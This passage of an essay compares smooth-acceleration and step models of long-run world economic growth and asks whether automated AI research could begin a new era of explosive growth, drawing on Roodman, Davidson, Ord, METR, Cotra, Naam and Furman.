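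Christiano wrote the longest reply to Garfinkel, and he accepted the central point about the data. According to the usual figures, output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. The same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied output by about 13,000, but in Roodman's series it rose only 49-fold, so growth must have sped up well before the Industrial Revolution. This argument depends heavily on the estimate of output in the year 1, and Roodman cites a 75% margin of error for population that year. If output was 75% higher than his figure, it grew 86-fold in the 10,000 years before and doubled in the 1,500 years after, which is almost exactly the same yearly rate, with no acceleration between the two periods.

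However, removing the figures between 1 and 1500 does not favor steps. Christiano noted that the near-stagnation of those centuries and the recent slowdown were the two main pieces of numerical evidence against smooth acceleration. Without those figures, he was left with the large acceleration over the whole record and the well-documented acceleration after 1500, both of which a smooth model explains.

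He also argued that the smooth model deserves more credence before considering the data, because the three-exponential model has more parameters, each of which could have had many other values. Even someone who considers the two kinds of model equally likely must divide the probability of "three exponentials" among all those combinations, so any particular version is less likely than a particular smooth curve. He thought that people take the three-exponential model seriously only because historians speak of two revolutions, and that Garfinkel could not rely on that tradition while rejecting other guesswork about the distant past.

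The argument about parameters is sound, but it assumes that growth responds to the size of the economy. If so, evidence is best weighed by how much the economy grew instead of how many years passed. GWP grew by 2.2 tenfold steps between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and by another 2.4 between 1500 and 2019, so Christiano gives the two periods about equal weight, and losing part of the first would not ruin his case. This weighting also makes the recent slowdown more serious, because three doublings without acceleration since 1960 are as much evidence against him as three doublings that took thousands of years in antiquity.

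### Erdil and Christiano

Two years later Christiano made a similar case against Erdil, whose essay treats farming and industry as separate phases. He proposed simulating ten histories from Roodman's smooth random model, fitting a sum of exponentials to each while leaving Hanson's parameter for the sharpness of transitions free, and comparing the results with the fit to real history. Christiano expected the simulated histories to look about as step-like as the real one, in which case Hanson's good fit would not be evidence of steps.

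Erdil agreed that the experiment was worth doing and said he would try it when he had time. Christiano had already done something like it informally. He told Garfinkel that he had spent some time fitting curves to random growth models, and that single runs looked much like the curves in the archaeological papers. Neither man gave figures, and nobody appears to have published the experiment since. It would not be difficult, because Roodman's code is public. A full version would also simulate histories that do contain steps and check how often a smooth model fits them just as well.

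Erdil's main evidence was that Roodman's predictions were too low after 1820 and too high after 1990. He said a smooth model would fail in this way if history had phases. Christiano thought the errors reflected influences that persist, such as the quality of institutions or a run of easy or hard inventions. A smooth model could include these with one extra parameter for how long they last. He suspected that Roodman's model would still forecast better than the sum of exponentials if both were refitted every 100 years and scored on the next 100. Nobody seems to have run that comparison either.

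Christiano and Erdil made more progress by looking at a single country, because industry's spread around the world can make a sudden step look gradual in global data. In the estimates Christiano cited, the British economy grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from 1781 until the early twentieth century, and it passed 3% only later. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in about 115 years, whereas other farming societies took more than a thousand. Christiano asked whether the transition had already happened by 1476. Erdil had placed it between the early seventeenth century and the end of the Napoleonic Wars, partly because income per person broke from its trend in the mid-1600s. He now recognized that the English Civil War might explain that break, which does not appear in total output. He accepted the British figures as evidence for smoother growth and said the picture was less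 clear than he had thought.

Erdil also sketched a fairer rival to Roodman's model. Instead of fitting each phase separately, it would draw the phases from common distributions:

- one parameter for how many doublings a phase lasts
- two for how much faster each phase is than the last
- one for random variation from year to year
- one for how gradual the transitions are

This model has five parameters, compared with four in Roodman's. The comparison would be fair only if the fit averaged over all possible dates and speeds of the phases, because choosing the best-fitting ones would reintroduce them as extra parameters. Erdil has not published a fit of this model.

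He wanted to judge the models on whether they could forecast when output would grow more than eightfold in the same length of time as its previous doubling. Christiano replied that history contains at most one case of such growth, while Erdil counted two, one for each revolution. In Roodman's series, growth passes that threshold for every reading from 1500 to 1870, but those periods overlap and amount to a single episode. With one or two cases to score, the result would depend mostly on how each forecaster set up the model.

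### AI Impacts' two checks

A simpler test needs no fitted model. Christiano defined a slow transition to advanced AI as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and likewise over eight years before it first doubles in two. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks whether, every time output doubled in n years in the past, it had already completed a doubling in 4n years or less.

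With two exceptions, each doubling of output followed an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also roughly doubled in the 6,000 years before 4000 BCE. Passing the test would require an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less, but AI Impacts estimates that a doubling at the previous pace would have taken about 45,000 years. Both exceptions also appear in Roodman's series.

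On a smooth curve, each doubling is 2^B times as fast as the one before, so history fails the check only if B is above two, meaning that growth speeds up more than a hundredfold with each tenfold step. The Industrial Revolution passes, so world output did not switch abruptly from doubling every few centuries to doubling every few decades. A step spread over two or three centuries, like the one Garfinkel describes, also passes.

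The exceptions are around the beginning of farming, where Christiano also finds a sudden change most believable. If people both forage and farm, and only farming is expanding, growth in total food will rise sharply once farming supplies a large share. The evidence for a step is better for farming than for industry, although it comes from the least reliable numbers. The first exception depends on estimates that population rose from 7 million to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and it would vanish if the earlier figure were 8 million.

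AI Impacts also used DeLong's series to estimate how growth scales with the size of the economy. Each time the economy doubled, the amount it added per year rose by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, compared with a factor of two under exponential growth. This puts B between 0.5 and 0.75, which means growth speeds up by a factor of 3.2 to 5.6 per tenfold step. AI Impacts describes growth rates as rising roughly in proportion to size, but that would require a B of one, so the numerical estimate is the better guide.

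This range includes Roodman's 0.55, but the agreement is weak evidence for smooth acceleration, because the two series share most of their early population figures and Hanson's curve, which has steps built into it, also averages about 0.55. The change in explosion date with the period used is more informative. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 a date of about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 a date in the late twentieth century. All three would agree on a perfectly smooth curve, so differences of a century or more show that any smooth trend has a great deal of noise around it, whether or not there are also steps.

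### What depends on the answer

Holden Karnofsky, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used the smooth curve to support his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes, he asks what would be left of that argument if better data showed that growth came in steps. He is far from confident, but his best guess is that the record fits acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously.

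He would replace the projection to 2047 with Hanson's, which also has growth changing dramatically within about a century. Growth might then reach physical limits later, somewhat into the twenty-second century.

His case also rests partly on economic theory. In most standard growth models, output explodes if machines take over both research and the production of goods. That result doesn't depend on what happened in 3000 BCE, but he would trust it somewhat less if the past showed no sign of the same feedback.

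He also uses history to answer people who demand overwhelming evidence for any forecast of transformative AI on the grounds that such AI would break a long pattern of steady growth. Both the sudden-step and smooth-acceleration views support this reply, because long-run growth is not steady in either. Christiano uses the long record in much the same way, concluding only that another acceleration may or may not come soon. He told Garfinkel that losing every point in their argument would not change that conclusion.

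Karnofsky is considering a series of steps, whereas Garfinkel's alternative is a single transition. If Garfinkel is right, Hanson's projection could not replace Roodman's, because a single transition provides no spacing or ratio between jumps to extrapolate. The transition would still show that growth can change greatly within a few centuries, but any date for the next change would have to come from evidence about present-day technology.

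## Projecting the next era, and the case of artificial intelligence

Projecting a model fitted to past growth assumes that growth will speed up by the same factor for at least one more era, and that something can cause the speed-up. At 3% growth, the fifth tenfold step in GWP ends in about 2045, after 72 years. The sixth would end in about 2063 if it is a quarter as long, in line with the historical average, or in about 2122 if growth stays at 3%. The historical record isn't enough to decide between these dates, because rising population drove much of the earlier acceleration and no longer does. Hanson's next growth mode, Goth's next revolution and Christiano's schedule of doublings also need a new cause, and AI is the leading candidate.

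The trend by itself has already failed once as a forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses Roodman's data to date when world growth first passed 0.03% a year (5000 BCE), 0.3% (1400) and 3% (shortly after 1900). The gaps between these dates were 6,400 and about 500 years, so a naive extrapolation puts growth at 30% within a few decades. But if the next gap had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have lasted about 40 years, and growth would have passed 30% in the 1940s.

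### Letting machines do research

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calls growth in world output of more than 30% a year "explosive". At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years and rises tenfold in 8.8 years.

His argument depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that their stocks rise when output rises. For most of the last 10,000 years, labor, capital and technology were all accumulable, and together they had increasing returns. He dates the fall in births from about 1880. After that, labor was no longer accumulable, and capital and technology alone could not keep growth accelerating. AI that could replace human workers and researchers would make labor accumulable again, because an economy can build more machines whenever it has more output. More ideas would then lead to more output, which would lead to more AI systems and, in turn, more ideas.

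Machines that only replaced workers, without improving technology, would raise growth much less. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output, a quarter of output goes into new capital, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 3.3% a year. Normally this growth fades unless technology or the workforce grows as well, because extra machines with nobody to run them add little. If machines can do the workers' jobs, growth continues, but only at 3.3%. Growth of 30% at the same rate of investment would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.40 a year instead of 33 cents.

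Better technology can close that gap. When capital does all the work, every improvement in technology raises the growth rate, not just the level of output. This helps explain why the growth models Davidson examined, many of them designed for the steady growth of the last century, typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labor.

They don't give a date. If the old feedback returned today, with an acceleration exponent of 0.55 and growth starting at 3%, growth would take about 55 years to reach 30% on the smooth curve, arriving around 2080. If the feedback returned in 2045, growth wouldn't reach 30% until 2100. Explosive growth this century therefore requires the feedback either to return early or to be stronger than before.

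Davidson considers many objections, including that such growth is far outside anything observed, that a few tasks machines can't do might hold back the rest, and that no part of the economy showed signs of it. The last objection has weakened since 2021. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But small sectors often grow fast without changing the growth rate of the whole economy.

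Economists were also skeptical. In the survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. The organizers had shown them growth rates for the twentieth century but not the longer record, and never asked directly about explosive growth, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would have judged Davidson's argument. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also finds stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth will probably mean fewer new researchers.

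### When the loop is strong enough

In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek ask when automated AI research leads to explosive growth. As Ord describes it, their model starts with AI that does research as well as people do. The capability measure, A, is the AI's computational efficiency, or the work it does per unit of computing power.

Ord's simplified version starts from a form of Jones's rule for the growth of ideas:

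yearly gain in A = g · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here g is productivity per researcher and L is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ is at most one, and it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, L is computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, A. Substituting this gives:

yearly gain in A = g · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

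This is the smooth equation again, with B equal to λ − β. If computing power stays fixed, growth in efficiency accelerates only when λ is larger than β, meaning that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the slowdown from harder problems. With λ at 0.7, each tenfold gain in efficiency doubles the growth rate if β is 0.4, leaves it unchanged if β is 0.7 (exponential growth), and halves it if β is 1.

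The old population loop could speed up under a much weaker condition than the AI loop. In Kremer's model, with the values used earlier, doubling technology raised the population eightfold, whereas doubling AI efficiency only doubles AI labor. If λ is one, the population loop speeds up as long as β is below three, but the AI loop speeds up only if β is below one. The AI condition loosens if economic growth also pays for more chips, but that loop would be slower because chip production should grow much more slowly than software can improve. Ord therefore holds computing power constant.

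A rise in A is also not a rise in world output, or even in intelligence. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion, since it provides ever more researchers of the same quality. He thinks it may set a lower bound on what would happen, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### The time one loop takes

In all these equations, an improvement feeds back at once. In reality, a person or machine has to design the next system, build it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. Developing a successor to the lithography process that prints the most advanced chips could take decades, while improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops change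 only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and capability grows without limit as the loops continue. Even enormous gains per loop can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

Suppose the first loop takes a year, each later loop is 10% shorter than the last, and each doubles capability. Infinitely many loops then fit into ten years. Now suppose no loop can take less than a month. The first 24 loops are unaffected and take 9.2 years. Nine more loops fit into the remaining 0.8 years, instead of infinitely many. After the 24th loop, capability doubles every month, which is extremely fast but exponential.

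A floor on generation time doesn't always produce exponential growth. As in the earlier example of an economy that adjusts its growth rate every ten years, growth keeps accelerating if each loop brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord thinks it plausible that each loop would instead raise capability by a fixed proportion, and then expects a sequence of phases, which convert neatly into speed-up factors:

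| Phase | What happens | Speed-up factor per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research, and capability grows exponentially | 1 |
| 1 | AI takes over and generation times fall | Above 1 |
| 2 | Generation times reach their minimum | 1, with much shorter eras |
| 3 | Capability approaches a ceiling | Below 1 |

On this account, an AI takeoff looks more like a change between two of Hanson's growth modes than like Roodman's curve. Phase 1 resembles a hyperbola, so a hyperbola fitted during that phase would match the data well but give a misleading singularity date.

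Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can't show which kind of growth is under way. If an AI system's monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, many readers would conclude that it was heading for a singularity. If the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the first four tenfold steps would take about 6.8, 2.8, 2.2 and 1.8 months, but the eras would shrink too slowly for their total length to be finite, so there would be no singularity. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than another growth rate.

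The dangers he describes don't depend on acceleration. If AI made research permanently ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Eras would shrink to a tenth of their previous length and then stay that length.

### A shortest possible era

The world economy has a similar limit if factories and power stations take a minimum time to build. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the growth rate starts at 3%, B is 0.55 and the curve reaches infinity in year 61. Here the growth rate follows the curve until a tenfold rise takes the shortest time allowed, then stays constant.

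| Shortest possible era | Fastest growth (per year) | Year in which growth stops accelerating | Output in year 60 (start = 1) | Output in year 70 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | Never | 4,300 | Already infinite |
| 1 year | 900% | 60 | 4,100 | 41 trillion |
| 5 years | 58% | 57 | 670 | 67,000 |
| 20 years | 12.2% | 45 | 66 | 210 |

Any minimum era length removes the singularity, but a minimum of one year makes almost no difference before year 60. Growth could still be explosive without a singularity. Davidson's threshold of 30% annual growth corresponds to an era of 8.8 years, so only a longer minimum would keep growth below it. A useful forecast would therefore estimate how quickly an automated economy could build more of itself, which can't be inferred from the singularity date.

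### Dividing the remaining work by a multiplier

Forecasts of AI often use the same arithmetic with milestones in place of tenfold steps. A forecaster estimates how long the next milestone would take at the old human pace, then divides by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research now goes. If each milestone needs 18 months at the old pace and the multipliers are 2, 6 and 18, the waits are nine months, three months and one month. If the multiplier kept tripling, infinitely many milestones would arrive within 13.5 months.

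The best evidence on the current multiplier comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

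Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess. The index also measures well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are starting to approach the maximum scores on its benchmarks.

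Other data had already shown an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight-line, hyperbolic and other trends by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration could therefore reflect one new technique rather than a feedback loop that will keep speeding up.

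Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labor, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes through four steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute grows no faster than before, software must supply the whole speed-up, so it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (This range follows if software provided between half and two thirds of earlier progress.) Cotra widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
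2. Software research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, doubling labor raises progress by a factor of only about 1.4, so the required increase in labor is the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.
4. Anthropic's employees informally report a figure of about 12, close to this estimate.

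The agreement in the last step is encouraging but limited, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. The second step also weakens the case for a loop that relies on software alone. If labor and experiments matter equally, λ is at most about one half, and efficiency accelerates at fixed computing power only if β is smaller than λ.

Within a week, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had used METR's estimate to forecast dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the part of the multiplier due to AI at 1.7. Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI that a company would choose alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had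 given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their simplest extrapolation gives July or September 2027, eight to ten months after they published. If work now goes twice as fast as before, that is roughly 18 months of work at the old pace. With that much work left, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the multiplier puts the milestone between May 2027 and January 2028. If 36 months of work remained, a multiplier of two would put it in May 2028. The amount of work left therefore matters at least as much as the multiplier, and nobody can measure it directly.

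| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent progress in research judgment continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in how much AI speeds up employees, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |

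The methods agree fairly well, but several rely on data from the same company, so they are not independent. The earliest date also comes from a model that had been wrong. Before METR published its results, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that reached that speed-up selects unusual settings. Lifland and colleagues had no firm explanation for the model's error.

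### How long a task AI can finish at work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasts of this kind start from too high a level of ability. A standard measure of this ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given chance of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of this measure with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, even for the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

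For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds the gap grew between June and October.

A fixed gap would only delay what a forecast predicts. A factor of 33 is 1.5 tenfold steps in task length, or five doublings, so if the horizon doubled every four months, real work would lag by 20 months. A growing gap matters more because it means the forecast has the wrong step rate, so the delay gets longer over time. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing covers only a few months.

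The size of the gap also depends on the 80% threshold. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running its models. An agent that succeeds about half the time on a three-hour task is useful if a person can check the result quickly and try again, but much less useful in an automated loop that nobody checks.

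Naam and METR could both be right. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, while Naam measures what models at two other companies can already do, and the pace of progress can double even when capabilities are still low. But the 2027 dates require both fast progress and a short distance left to cover, and Naam's data are evidence against the short distance. Better data on the same measure would not fully settle the matter because, as Ord points out, a time horizon could become infinite once a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, even if it still lacked other abilities that research requires.

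### AI research and the wider economy

Even a large speed-up in AI research can leave world output almost unchanged for years. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a tenfold increase in research labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly predicts that overall progress will lag behind the company's measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. Better models then have to spread through companies that also depend on people, buildings and machinery.

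In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates how much the data center boom has raised US GDP, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which the boom never happened. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. This raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%, about three months of ordinary US growth.

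These effects come from demand and change the level of output. A new era requires a lasting rise in the growth rate, which has to come from productivity. Furman leaves productivity out of the calculation and calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large." Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, also find a small effect, and attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

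Furman's estimate may be somewhat low. He cautions in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses to any change. Imported chips also count as output in the countries that make them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so extra spending of 1.3% of its GDP is roughly a third of a percent of GWP, which is still less than two months of world growth at 3% a year.

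Bottlenecks can also limit how many tenfold steps automation provides. Suppose the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. If machines do 90% of the work at no cost and everyone moves to the remaining 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. A second tenfold rise requires machines to do 99% of the work, and a third requires 99.9%. This is the pessimistic case, because real economies can partly substitute one task for another. Still, it shows how AI could transform most jobs and deliver only one tenfold step.

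### Recognizing a new era

Output will complete the next tenfold step even if growth stays at 3%, so only a higher growth rate can show that a new kind of era has begun. The higher rate also has to last long enough to rule out an ordinary boom.

A rough calculation shows how long that takes. Suppose yearly world growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, about as much as in recent decades, and that one year's deviation doesn't affect the next. The table gives the number of years before average growth would be three standard errors above a comparison rate. The comparison rates are today's 3% and the roughly 5% of the postwar boom, which was not followed by a further acceleration.

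| New growth rate | Years to distinguish it from 3% | Years to distinguish it from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 5 | Impossible |
| 6% | 3 | About 20 |
| 7% | 2 | About 5 |
| 10.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |

A reasonable test is therefore average growth of at least 7% a year over five years. Christiano's schedule, in which output doubles between 2025 and 2035, would largely pass or fail this test by 2030. The 10.6% in the table is today's rate multiplied by 3.5, the speed-up for one tenfold step in Roodman's fit. Growth at that rate for a single year would be higher than in any year since 1950, but two or three years would be a safer test, because growth can rebound sharply after a recession. Measuring growth from the peak before the recession avoids most of that problem.

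Passing the test would show that growth had jumped, but not that it would keep accelerating. If growth started at 7% and followed the old curve, output would double in about eight years and growth would reach 10%. Under a new constant mode, growth would still be 7%. Telling the two apart would therefore take roughly a decade of data from the start of the new era, or less if growth rose much faster than the old curve implies. On a path like Hanson's, with output doubling every few weeks, output would double many times before annual statistics were available.
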